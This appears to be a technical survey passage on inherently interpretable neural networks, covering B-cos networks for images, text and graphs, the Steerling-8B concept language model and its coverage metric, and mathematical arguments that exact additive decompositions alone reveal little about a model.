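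To measure "the right place", Böhle and colleagues arranged nine ImageNet photographs of different classes in a grid and calculated what share of the positive contributions to a class fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread would score 11%. A B-cos version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients, a common post-hoc method (one that estimates contributions after training), scored 57.5% on the same model and 26.9% on the conventional ResNet-50. They acknowledge that a faithful explanation scores lower on this measure if the model really does draw on a neighbouring photograph.

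The loss of accuracy depended on the architecture and the training recipe. Under the standard recipe, ResNet-50 lost 0.2 points and no other convolutional network lost more than 2.0. Under a longer recipe, tuned for a conventional design, the loss was as high as 5.0 points. The smallest Vision Transformer lost 10.3 points and the largest lost 0.7.

With images, a person can also look at $W(x)$ itself. Böhle and colleagues represent each pixel with six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. Without the last three, a black pixel would be all zeros and could never contribute anything. The six weights for a pixel then translate back into a colour, and their size sets the pixel's opacity. The result looks like a cut-out of the object. It shows only pixels whose contribution is positive, but a viewer can still compare it with the photograph.

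Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image as a substitute for the missing bias terms, so their explanations highlighted the edges instead of the object. In an invented example with two classes, the top edge adds 6 to the logits for both "dog" and "cat", and the dog's features subtract 8 from "cat". The logits are 6 and −2, so the network correctly chooses "dog", but the exact explanation for "dog" highlights the top edge of the photograph. Subtracting the average logit over all classes made the explanations highlight the object again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training target so that the ideal logit for a wrong class was zero rather than strongly negative, and the highlighted edges disappeared. The networks had B-cos units before and after this change, so the architecture alone had not made their explanations readable.

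### Converting a language model

The developers of B-cos language models, which appeared in 2025, converted existing models instead of training from scratch. Others had already done this for vision models, using a fraction of the computation that full training requires. The developers took BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three Transformers that read a whole text at once, replaced linear layers with B-cos layers, removed the bias terms, and took out the activation functions in the prediction head. They then fine-tuned each converted model on a classification task, so that it learned the task while adapting to its new units. The main experiments concern classifiers, and the developers only begin to explore models that generate text.

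The remaining non-linear parts fit the scheme if one treats them as multiplication by something that depends on the input. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1. Attention is the more important case. It computes a table of attention weights $A(X)$ from all the token vectors $X$ and uses it to mix them:

$$\text{Att}(X) = A(X)\,V X = W(X)\,X.$$

For a given text, $A(X)$ is a table of numbers, so attention is one more matrix in the chain. As in a Backpack, the sum leaves out how the network computed those numbers.

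At the end of the chain, every token has a vector of weights for each class. The token's contribution to a class is the dot product of that vector and the token's input vector, which is the sum of its word, position and segment embeddings. Part of a highlighted word's score may therefore come from its position or segment.

The developers tested the explanations on news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). Their first measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's confidence falls after the tokens with the highest contributions are removed. For BERT, the built-in explanations scored an average of 14.6 points higher than the strongest post-hoc methods on a conventional model. The next table gives the scores for the other two models. The post-hoc columns show the best method's score for each task.

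| Model and task | Built-in B-cos explanation | Best post-hoc, same B-cos model | Best post-hoc, conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, news | 61.9 | 58.3 | 52.6 |
| DistilBERT, reviews | 75.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 57.2 | 44.7 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa, news | 62.5 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa, reviews | 75.2 | 74.7 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech | 51.3 | 51.5 | 46.9 |

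The middle column is the fairer comparison because it concerns the same model. The advantage there is usually smaller, and it disappears on hate speech with RoBERTa. Part of the gain over conventional models arises because the model's confidence depends more heavily on a few words, which any good method can find. The built-in explanations were much faster, though, taking 0.08 seconds for 100 film reviews, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest post-hoc method.

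In a text version of the photograph grid, the developers also joined two texts with different labels and measured what share of the positive contributions fell on the correct text. Together with comprehensiveness, this measure shows how much the alignment pressure itself adds. The figures are for BERT on hate speech.

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Share on the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
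| Conventional, with $W(x)x$ read off | 80.8 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| B-cos conversion with $B = 1$ | 78.1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| Full B-cos conversion | 78.6 | 59.7 | 77.6 |

Most of the improvement in comprehensiveness came before any alignment pressure, from changes such as dropping the biases and switching the loss. In a separate set of runs, the step from $B = 1$ to $B = 1.5$ added 4.6 points rather than 2.5. The improvement in locating the correct text came entirely from the last step. So alignment helps in text in a way that exactness doesn't, but it accounts for less of the improvement than the headline comparison suggests.

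The developers describe task performance as comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, which means about 70% more errors. Pretraining the converted model further on Wikipedia before fine-tuning raised accuracy to 91.8%.

For the human evaluation, five master's and doctoral students in computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations for 50 short texts, half from the hate-speech task and half news items. The developers chose texts on which the B-cos and conventional BERT models predicted the same label. Each text had four explanations in random order, one from the B-cos model and three from strong post-hoc methods, with helpful words in green and unhelpful ones in red. The students rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could understand each explanation and how closely it agreed with their own reasoning. The B-cos explanations scored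 significantly higher on both scales after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is evidence that people like the explanations. But under the instructions, only explanations that highlighted just the most relevant words could get the top mark for understanding, which favours any method with sparse highlights. The students also could not tell whether an explanation was true of the model. The developers warn that an explanation can be easy to follow without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

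### Graphs

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) argue in *B-cos GNNs* that the B-cos decomposition has interpretive content "beyond formal exactness", because a B-cos unit responds strongly only when its weights match its input. The output of a ReLU network can be written as the same kind of exact sum, but its weights cannot in general be read as matching the input.

The idea extends to graph networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and passes the total through a small network. Addition is already linear, so only the small networks need to be built from B-cos units. The prediction then splits into a contribution from each feature of each node.

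Graphs make a good test because researchers can build datasets in which they know which nodes determine the label. In one dataset that Groß and colleagues built, each molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms. The label is one of nine classes, determined by the halogen (chlorine, fluorine or bromine) and the relative position of the two atoms on the ring. The correct explanation is the ring's six carbons and the two halogens. Groß and colleagues took the eight atoms with the largest contributions and divided the number of correct ones by the number of distinct atoms in the selected and correct sets combined, so seven correct atoms would score 7/9, or 0.78. The B-cos network averaged 0.96, and the best competing method, integrated gradients on a conventional network, averaged 0.83. On artificial graphs with a planted pattern the scores were 0.84 and 0.57, and on handwritten digits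 turned into graphs they were 0.91 and 0.63.

This came with worse classification on two chemical datasets without known explanations. The network's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was 0.72 on compounds screened against lung cancer and 0.73 on HIV inhibitors, compared with 0.80 and 0.79 for a conventional network. On the digits, it scored higher than the conventional network, 0.93 compared with 0.86.

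Groß and colleagues state that their scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with a known answer, and that they rely on the exact sum for faithfulness. Both parts of this argument have a weakness when applied to the molecules. The same eight atoms are the right answer for all nine classes, so a perfect score does not show why the network predicted one arrangement of the halogens over another. This version of the network also adds information about the bonds to the atoms' vectors without giving the bonds their own contributions, so whatever the bonds add to the logit is not attributed to any atom. The position vectors in Vision Transformers raise a similar problem.

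### What a reader of text can see

A row of $W(x)$ for an image has six numbers per pixel, which can be converted into colours. A row for a text has 768 numbers per token in a model the size of BERT, and none of them represents anything a person could name. The explanation shown to the reader contains only the dot product of these numbers with the token's vector, which is one number per token.

A token's contribution equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the token's vector times the cosine between them. Suppose "bank" contributes 1.8 and its vector has length 5. The weight vector might have length 0.36 and a cosine of 1, meaning it points in the same direction as the token's vector, or it might have length 3 and a cosine of 0.12, which is close to a right angle. The reader sees 1.8 in both cases. The case for B-cos over ReLU networks was that a person could look at the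 weights and recognise something in them. Here, both kinds of network give the reader a list of signed numbers, so any difference has to appear in which tokens get the large ones.

The developers' evidence is indirect in this way. They measured the cosines inside BERT on 100 texts from the hate-speech data, and the models with $B = 1.5$ and $B = 2.5$ generally had better aligned weights than the conventional model. The contributions also became more concentrated, as their entropy, which is lower when a few tokens receive most of the total, fell from 3.09 at $B = 1$ to 2.58 at 1.5 and 1.89 at 2.5. Highlights on a few relevant words are easier to read, and the students' ratings are consistent with this.

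But concentrating the contributions on fewer tokens is a poor substitute for visible alignment with the input. Comprehensiveness rose from 55.1 at $B = 1$ to 59.6 at 1.5, then fell to 27.1 at 2.5, so the sparsest explanations were the worst guide to which tokens the model depended on. The developers suggest that when nearly all contributions are close to zero, the ranking of the remaining tokens means little. Accuracy also fell, from 78.6% to 73.6%, and more credit went to the markers at the beginning and end of the text, which carry no content.

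Strong alignment pressure also made the model rely more on single words. Of the test texts containing the word "black", 49% were labelled "toxic". The conventional model classified 53% of them as toxic, while the B-cos model classified 57% as toxic at $B = 1.5$ and 74% at $B = 2.5$. In one harmless sentence that the $B = 2.5$ model classified as toxic with 99.7% confidence, most of the contribution came from "blacks". When the developers changed the word to "whites", the confidence dropped to 6.8%. The explanation had identified the right word, but only the substitution showed that the prediction depended on which group the sentence mentioned.

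## The view that the components must be named and tested

Guide Labs includes tests like the B-cos word swap in its definition of an interpretable model. The definition requires that the contributions add up exactly to the model's output, that they predict what happens when someone edits a component, and that the components have names people understand.

The design goes back to concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. Such a model first estimates a set of human-chosen concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for example, might estimate how far the joint has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are, then combine the estimates with fixed weights. A short list of concepts may be enough for that task, but no list covers everything that matters for predicting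 the next word of a text, so a 2024 extension to generative models added a second set of unlabelled variables for whatever the labelled ones leave out. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, uses this design. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), an outside study, describes it as the largest publicly available language model built to be interpretable.

### Five conditions

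Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable used to compute the logit, paired with a human-readable "semantic card" that describes what the variable represents. The card has a short label, a one-sentence description and a list of characteristic words. They use five conditions to determine whether a model counts as inherently interpretable.

| Condition | Requirement | What should secure it in Steerling-8B |
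|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The credited variables are part of the computation of the logit | A concept module between the Transformer and the output |
| Agreement | The scores predict the effect of an edit to within a tolerance ξ | A linear path from concepts to logits |
| Validity | The edits are of a kind the model met in training | Training on text with masked words |
| Interpretation | Each card accurately describes what its variable encodes | Concept labels on the training text |
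| Coverage | The variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | Extra training losses |

Agreement requires predicting the effect of an edit from the scores alone, before running the edited model. If a concept contributes 1.8 to a logit, halving its activation should lower the logit by 0.9, and the condition holds if the observed change is within ξ of that prediction. In an additive design, ξ can be zero if every other term, including the residual, stays fixed during the edit.

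The validity condition addresses a problem with older methods, which often measure how much a word mattered by blanking it out and checking how the output changes. Most language models are not trained on blanked-out words, so the change may only show how they react to unfamiliar input. For edits to concepts, validity restricts the new activations to values that have already occurred in the model. Guide Labs encountered this problem with the first trained version of Steerling-8B, which had not been trained with injected concepts and responded badly to steering.

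Madsen and colleagues group the first three conditions as causal faithfulness and the other two as semantic faithfulness. A model can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. In their example, a variable labeled "sports" also carries information about gender, which is called concept leakage. The variable's contribution still predicts the effect of every edit, but someone reading the card would wrongly think the variable is only about sports.

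The definition is always relative to a particular type of attribution, family of edits, and choice of ξ and ζ, so a model might meet it for concepts but not for input tokens. Madsen and colleagues call this a targeted guarantee. The Transformer that supplies the concept activations can remain opaque without breaking any of the five conditions. This makes the position modest and fairly easy to check, but it also gives whoever sets the thresholds a lot of discretion, since almost any model with a concept module could meet a ζ of 0.1.

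### Where the names come from

Guide Labs fixed the names before it trained the model. Its labelling system, Atlas, split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks (about 150 tokens each for web text). A language model, Mistral-Small, tagged each chunk with short phrases for its topic, purpose and tone, which yielded 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs grouped these into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that failed a coherence test. Mistral-Small named the rest, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. The final vocabulary has 33,732 entries, of which about 33,600 are topics. The others label tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment.

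A smaller model then applied the labels to 11 billion chunks of training text. Language models had also invented the names, although people in a small blind study rated them at least as highly as human-written ones. Each label indicates that a concept is present somewhere in a chunk, but not which words express it.

### From hidden state to logit

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask marker replaces some tokens and the model predicts the originals. It generates text by filling in masked positions in blocks of 64 tokens. For each position, a 32-layer Transformer produces a hidden state $h$ with 4,096 entries. An ordinary model computes its logits directly from $h$, but Steerling-8B first passes $h$ through the concept module.

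The module has two small networks, called heads. One computes an activation for each of the 33,732 named concepts. The other does the same for 101,196 concepts without names, which Guide Labs calls "unknown" or "discovered":

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)).$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number separately into the range from 0 to 1. These activations are the weights of the sum. In a Backpack the weights for each sense number share a fixed budget, but here one activation can rise without lowering any other. Each concept also has a vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, that stays the same in every text. The module scales the vectors by their activations and adds them:

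$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

It then computes the residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, and passes $\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$ to the output stage. The residual guarantees that this total equals $h$, whatever the heads have computed. Because the output stage is linear, the logit for a word $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

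Within the first term, named concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$. Because $K_i \cdot W_y$ is constant once training ends and the activation $k_i$ is never negative, each named concept favours the same words in every text, as the senses of the original Backpack do.

Suppose the model has to fill in a masked word after "savings bank". The logit for "loan" might break down as follows (the concepts and numbers are invented).

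| Component | Activation | Fixed effect on "loan" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Retail banking" (named) | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| "Informal tone" (named) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Discovered concept 70,412 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.7 |
| Logit for "loan" | | | 3.2 |

The first row is easier to understand than "bank, sense 1". A reader who knows what retail banking is can see why it should favour "loan", and can object if it appears in a text about rivers. The third row is no easier to understand than a sense number, and the fourth has no label at all.

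For longer passages, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a chunk. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises spreading the risk. The top concepts for part of the answer are "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), "Retail Speculative Trading" (0.0094), "Small Number Representations" (0.0085) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064). Three of these are about the subject and two are about how the answer is written. The names make sense, but the list doesn't include a total, so a reader cannot tell how much of the output the five concepts account for.

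### Training the model to use its concepts

The arithmetic allows the residual to carry nearly the whole prediction, which would make the decomposition what Madsen and colleagues call "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, Guide Labs trains the model with four losses. One is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which penalises bad guesses about masked tokens.

The concept loss teaches the named head to detect the labelled concepts. As the labels apply to whole chunks, the loss combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at each token $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

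$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, the chunk probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong activation is enough to make it high, and the model has to learn where in the chunk to place that activation. The loss also discourages weak activations across the chunk, since an activation of 0.01 on each of 150 tokens already gives a probability of 0.78.

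The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed head. Its target is the hidden state minus the part that the correct named concepts would supply:

$$\hat{u}^{\text{target}} = h - \sum_i k_i^{\text{label}} K_i.$$

The unnamed head thus learns to produce everything that the names leave out, and the better it does this, the smaller the residual becomes.

The independence loss discourages the unnamed head from repeating what the named concepts already express. For a batch of $B$ positions, let $\Phi$ contain the named parts $\hat{k}$ and $\Psi$ the unnamed parts $\hat{u}$, each with its average over the batch subtracted. With $d$ as the number of entries in the hidden state, the loss is

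$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(B-1)} \left\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \right\rVert_F^2.$$

This loss sums the squared covariances between each entry of one part and each entry of the other. It is zero when no entry of one part tends to rise or fall with any entry of the other. The loss updates only the unnamed head.

Two further measures affect what passes through the sum. The named head's predictions are poor early in training, so Guide Labs replaced its activations with the correct labels, at first always and later half of the time. In a smaller trial model, completely phasing out the correct labels left language performance unchanged, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well (about 2.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.7). Guide Labs also applied dropout to the residual, randomly removing it during training at a rate of 0.1. This encourages the model to put information into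 its concepts, because the residual is not always available.

Guide Labs followed the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens with a "mid-training" run of 150 billion. In this second run, it raised the residual dropout to 0.3, phased out the correct labels and extended the independence loss to the residual. It also limited each prediction to the 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts with the strongest activations, so an exact explanation of a logit contains at most 160 of the nearly 135,000 concepts.

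### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues take the size of each of the three parts of a logit, ignoring its sign, and calculate what share belongs to the concepts:

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

In the invented "loan" example, the named part is 1.6, the unnamed part 0.9 and the residual 0.7, so the concept contribution is 2.5/3.2, or 0.78. For Steerling-8B, the average concept contribution over held-out text rose from a low of 0.62 early in training to 0.851 at the end of the main run. Mid-training raised it to 0.876. Several settings changed at once, so it is hard to say which produced the gain.

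The figure also tended to rise with computing power across a series of smaller models. Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from those models to predict 0.919 for Steerling-8B, somewhat more than it achieved. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this measure and three others as tests of necessary properties. This seems right, because a low score would count against the design, but there would still be other things to check after a high one.

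Dropping the residual would bring the coverage score to 1.0, and an earlier version of the design had no residual. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described a module that passed only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ to the output, and found that models with it performed almost as well as ordinary ones. But when Madsen and colleagues later trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, its validation loss was clearly worse throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, against 0.36 with the residual. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. They point out that the perfect coverage score followed from the model's design and was not evidence of a better decomposition. They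 kept the residual because they could not tell how the damage would grow in a larger model.

The full design seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B. Both Llama models used at least twice as much computing power, so the comparison is weak evidence about the concept module itself. To measure the module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it. Loss fell slightly faster with added compute in the models that had the module, probably because it hurts the performance of the smallest ones, where it makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B.

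### Named and unnamed concepts in one figure

The coverage figure of 0.876 includes both named and unnamed concepts. The interpretation condition requires an accurate card for every credited variable, but the unnamed concepts have no cards when training ends. A reader who associates the figure with named concepts such as "Risk and Danger" is therefore likely to overestimate how much of the prediction the named concepts account for.

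The gap between the concept contribution and what the named concepts actually contribute could be almost any size because of how the unnamed head's training target is set. If both heads met their targets perfectly, the residual would be zero and the concept contribution would be 1.0, even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing. Ismail and colleagues described the unnamed part as the residual, since it stands for whatever remains after the named concepts. The present design adds a second residual, and only that one counts against coverage.

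One trial shows how sensitive concept contribution is to the unnamed part. Storing a separate vector of 4,096 entries for every unnamed concept takes a lot of memory, so Guide Labs builds all 101,196 vectors from combinations of 256 basic ones. This makes the table of vectors about 15 times smaller, but $\hat{u}$ can then vary in only 256 directions, so the residual has to supply more. In the smaller trial model, concept contribution was about 0.90 with full vectors and 0.80 with compressed ones. Both runs used the same list of named concepts, and those concepts matched their names equally well.

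The announcement of the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives only a combined share of "over 84%", and neither it nor the technical report states in its text how much of that figure comes from named concepts. The logit formula separates the two parts, and Guide Labs has released the model's weights and code, so an outsider could measure the split.

A model can detect a concept accurately even when that concept has little effect on its output. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for named concepts, meaning a text that contains a given concept nearly always gets a higher activation for it than a text that doesn't. But a concept with an activation of 0.99 can contribute almost nothing to a word's score if its vector is nearly at right angles to the word's vector.

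Another problem is that the formula uses absolute values, so large parts that cancel one another raise the score while adding little to the prediction. Suppose the named part contributes 100 to a logit, the unnamed part −99 and the residual 1. The concept contribution is 199/200, or 0.995, but the logit is only 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

Even without cancellation, the measure can mislead, because it is calculated for one logit at a time, whereas probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If the concepts add 10 to both "loan" and "account", while the residual adds 1 to "loan" and subtracts 1 from "account", the logits are 11 and 9. The concept contribution is 0.91 for each word, but "loan" is more probable only because of the residual. There is no sign that Steerling-8B typically behaves this way, but an average of 0.876 cannot rule it out.

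### The case for the figure

One of Guide Labs' answers to these objections is that the unnamed concepts are quite readable. Its paper *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels each one according to the words it promotes most. Some stand for British spellings, numbers written out as words, or "you" in six languages. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's own vectors, most unnamed concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30 and most named ones between 0.35 and 0.45, with a lot of overlap. A language model rated the crispness of both groups at about 7 or 8 out of 10.

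This makes the pooled figure more defensible, since an unnamed concept can be named later. But these labels are attached after training, and Madsen and colleagues are wary of such labels in others' work. They object to sparse autoencoders, which search a finished model for recurring directions, partly because nothing makes those directions meaningful to humans. The same is true of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts, although the model computes with them directly, so they satisfy nativeness.

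The independence loss partly guards against cancellation. If the unnamed part regularly fell whenever the named part rose, the two would have a negative covariance, which the loss would penalise. Mid-training reduced this loss by 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546. However, the loss misses constant cancellation, because its formula first subtracts the averages. If the named part contributed 100 at every position and the unnamed part contributed −99, both would become zero, and so would the loss. The loss would also be zero if the named part were zero throughout. We therefore cannot infer the relative size of the two parts from low dependence between them.

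The limit of 160 concepts makes each list short enough to read, but up to 128 of the 160 are unnamed. Because the limit applies to each token separately, the explanation of a ten-token phrase could involve 1,600 different concepts.

The best evidence comes from removing the residual from the trained model. Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. The test avoids both weaknesses of the formula. If the residual regularly determined whether the model chose "loan" or "account", removing it would change the answers, however large the other terms were. Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the model may keep picking the right option even when its logits shift quite a lot, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a residual that determines most of the model's predictions.

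Training without a residual hurt performance much more than removing the residual after training. This may be because the two experiments used models of very different sizes, or because the residual mainly helps while the heads are still learning and dropout then trains the model to work without it. Either way, the removal test left the unnamed concepts in place. Running the same benchmarks with both the residual and the unnamed concepts removed would show how much the model can do with its named concepts alone.

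## The view that exactness alone shows nothing

The views so far start from an exact sum and concern what else an explanation needs. A sceptic can object to that starting point because, if every function can be written as an exact sum, we learn nothing about a particular model by knowing that it has one. Three constructions make this objection mathematically precise.

### Weights that fit any function

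Let $f$ be any function that turns a list of numbers $x$ into a single number, and let $x$ be any input other than all zeros. Choose the weights

$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x}{\|x\|^2},$$

where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $x$, which is also $x \cdot x$. Then

$$w(x) \cdot x = \frac{f(x)\,(x \cdot x)}{\|x\|^2} = f(x).$$

The sum is exact, and it has the dynamic linear form $W(x)x$ that B-cos networks use.

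Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 10$. The squared length is 25, so the weights are (1.2, 1.6) and the contributions are 3.6 and 6.4. Every function that outputs 10 for this input gets the same two contributions. One such function is $10x_1/3$, which ignores the second input, yet the recipe still assigns 6.4 to that input. The shares of 36% and 64% come from the squares of 3 and 4, not from the function.

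Other weights give the same total. The vector (−4, 3) is at right angles to (3, 4), so adding it to the weights leaves the total unchanged. The weights become (−2.8, 4.6) and the contributions become −8.4 and 18.4, which still add up to 10. The first input now seems to have lowered the output. If no entry of $x$ is zero, one can pick any contributions with the right total and divide each by its input to find the weights.

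The recipe also gives perfect alignment whenever the output is positive, because its weights are a multiple of the input and their cosine with it is then exactly 1. No trained B-cos network matches this in practice. High alignment is therefore informative only if the weights come from the layers that compute the output, as they do in a B-cos network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned that freely varying weights explain nothing, and they require the weights to change slowly between similar inputs. Their formal definition limits the change in the weights near any input to $L$ times the change in the components, but $L$ can be any number and can differ from input to input. The recipe satisfies this condition away from zero for any function without jumps or infinitely steep slopes, which includes ordinary neural networks.

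The penalty they use in training is stricter because it pushes the weights towards the gradient of $f$, the rate at which the output changes with each input. For $10x_1/3$, the gradient gives contributions of 10 and 0, as it should, and rules out 3.6 and 6.4. For many functions, gradient weights do not give an exact sum over the raw inputs. The function $x_1^2 + 1$ also equals 10 at (3, 4), but its gradient there is (6, 0), which would give contributions of 18 and 0. Gradient weights can give an exact sum everywhere only if the function's output doubles whenever the input doubles. We would therefore learn something about the function from an exact sum with gradient weights, but not from one with arbitrary weights.

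Post-hoc methods can also split the same output into different exact sums. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) gives a general construction that splits any function into a sum by removing groups of inputs, and proves that every valid additive decomposition is a case of it. The parts depend on what "removing" an input means. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ at (3, 4) is 12. If a removed input becomes 0, the product is zero unless both inputs are present, so all 12 belongs to their interaction. If a removed input becomes 1, the 12 is the sum of a starting value of 1, contributions of 2 and 3 from the individual inputs, and 6 from their interaction.

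A method that reports one number per input must divide interactions among the inputs. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method, splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, point out that an input can therefore have a contribution of zero and still matter. For example, if an input adds 2 on its own and has an interaction of −4 with one other input, its contribution is 2 − 2 = 0.

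Changing what addition means can even make a nonlinear function exactly linear. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025) does this by placing a linear operator between two invertible networks, which define new vector spaces for the inputs and outputs. Similarly, if "adding" two positive numbers means multiplying them, squaring is linear, because $(ab)^2 = a^2 b^2$. This can be useful for calculation, but the parts no longer add up in the ordinary sense that readers expect of contributions.

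### A remainder that absorbs every error

The second construction concerns Steerling-8B. For any vectors $k$, $u$ and $h$ of the same length,

$$h = k + u + (h - k - u).$$

Steerling-8B's concept module relies on this identity, with the bracket as its residual. The identity would still hold if the two concept heads were untrained and their outputs were random. For example, if the untrained heads contributed 50 and −7 to a logit of 3.2, the residual would be −39.8 and the sum would be exact.

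An engineer could insert such a module just before the linear output stage of any trained Transformer without changing its predictions. The model would then have an exact decomposition into nearly 135,000 concepts, a quarter of them named.

The random module would also do well on some of Guide Labs' other conditions. If someone halves the contribution of 50 and holds the residual fixed, the logit falls by the predicted 25, which satisfies the agreement condition. But if the module recomputes the residual after the edit, the residual rises by 25 and the logit does not change. The coverage formula, which ignores signs, gives the concepts 57 out of 96.8, or 0.59. When the random parts are very large compared with the logit, the residual must be about as large as their sum, so the concepts' share cannot fall much below half. A module can therefore have a coverage score of 0.5 even if its concepts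 have learned nothing.

The random module would fail the interpretation condition because its labels would describe nothing. Guide Labs acknowledges in its technical report that the structural guarantee does not by itself ensure that the module learns useful concepts. The case for Steerling-8B therefore depends entirely on its training losses and on tests such as removing the residual, since the equation would hold without them.

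### Terms that can trade places

Generalized additive models seem better protected, because each term depends on only one input. Even here, a constant can move from one term to another without changing any prediction, although centring the terms settles where it goes. Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Zhang and colleagues describe the general case, known as concurvity, in which some function of one input nearly equals a combination of functions of the others. With two inputs, if $h_1(x_1) = h_2(x_2)$ throughout the data, then for any number $\Delta$

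$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big[f_1(x_1) + \Delta h_1(x_1)\big] + \big[f_2(x_2) - \Delta h_2(x_2)\big].$$

Suppose a model takes readings from two thermometers that have always agreed. The table compares three models that fit the data equally well.

| Model | Contributions when both read 2 | Prediction when both read 2 | Prediction when they read 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + x_2$ | 6 and 2 | 8 | 9 |
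| $x_1 + 3x_2$ | 2 and 6 | 8 | 11 |
| $-10x_1 + 14x_2$ | −20 and 28 | 8 | 22 |

Moving a constant between terms never changes a prediction, but moving a shared trend leaves predictions unchanged only while the inputs stay correlated, as the last column shows. These are strictly three different models, though nobody can tell them apart using the data.

One remedy is to penalise correlation between the shape functions during training. With two identical inputs, a model trained this way relies on one and drops the other, but the choice is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also tried the penalty on a harder target,

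$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. Each input has a slight downward effect of its own, while the joint term rises. Stronger penalties made the learned shape functions less correlated, but the functions still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, so it remained hard to say what either input contributed.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to understand. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single well-defined model may be enough for automating decisions, where predictable behaviour matters most. For learning about the data, they consider it safer to show experts several equally good models.

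Guide Labs sees the same problem in language models, where two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. To address this, it fixes the concept library and the additive form before training, so that every run reports contributions from the same list of concepts. The size of each contribution may still vary between runs. If "Retail banking" and a second concept always had the same activation, training could move any part of one concept's vector to the other's without changing any logit. Two runs could then report quite different contributions for these two concepts.

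### An exact linear map of an ordinary language model

Golden (2025) applied a construction like these to real models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* shows that the outputs of ordinary language models can be written as exact linear functions of their input vectors. The models were from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and needed no retraining.

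As in B-cos language models, the method treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by something that depends on the input. This includes normalisation, which divides a vector by its size. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes these multipliers at the values they took, and computes the derivative of the resulting function.

For example, the activation function Swish multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor at 0.88 gives the function $0.88x$, which matches the output exactly at $x = 2$. Multiplying $x$ by the ordinary derivative at that point, 1.09, gives 2.18 instead. At $x = 3$ the true output is 2.86, but the frozen version gives 2.64.

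For a whole model, the procedure gives one matrix per input token:

$$y = J_1 x_1 + \dots + J_n x_n.$$

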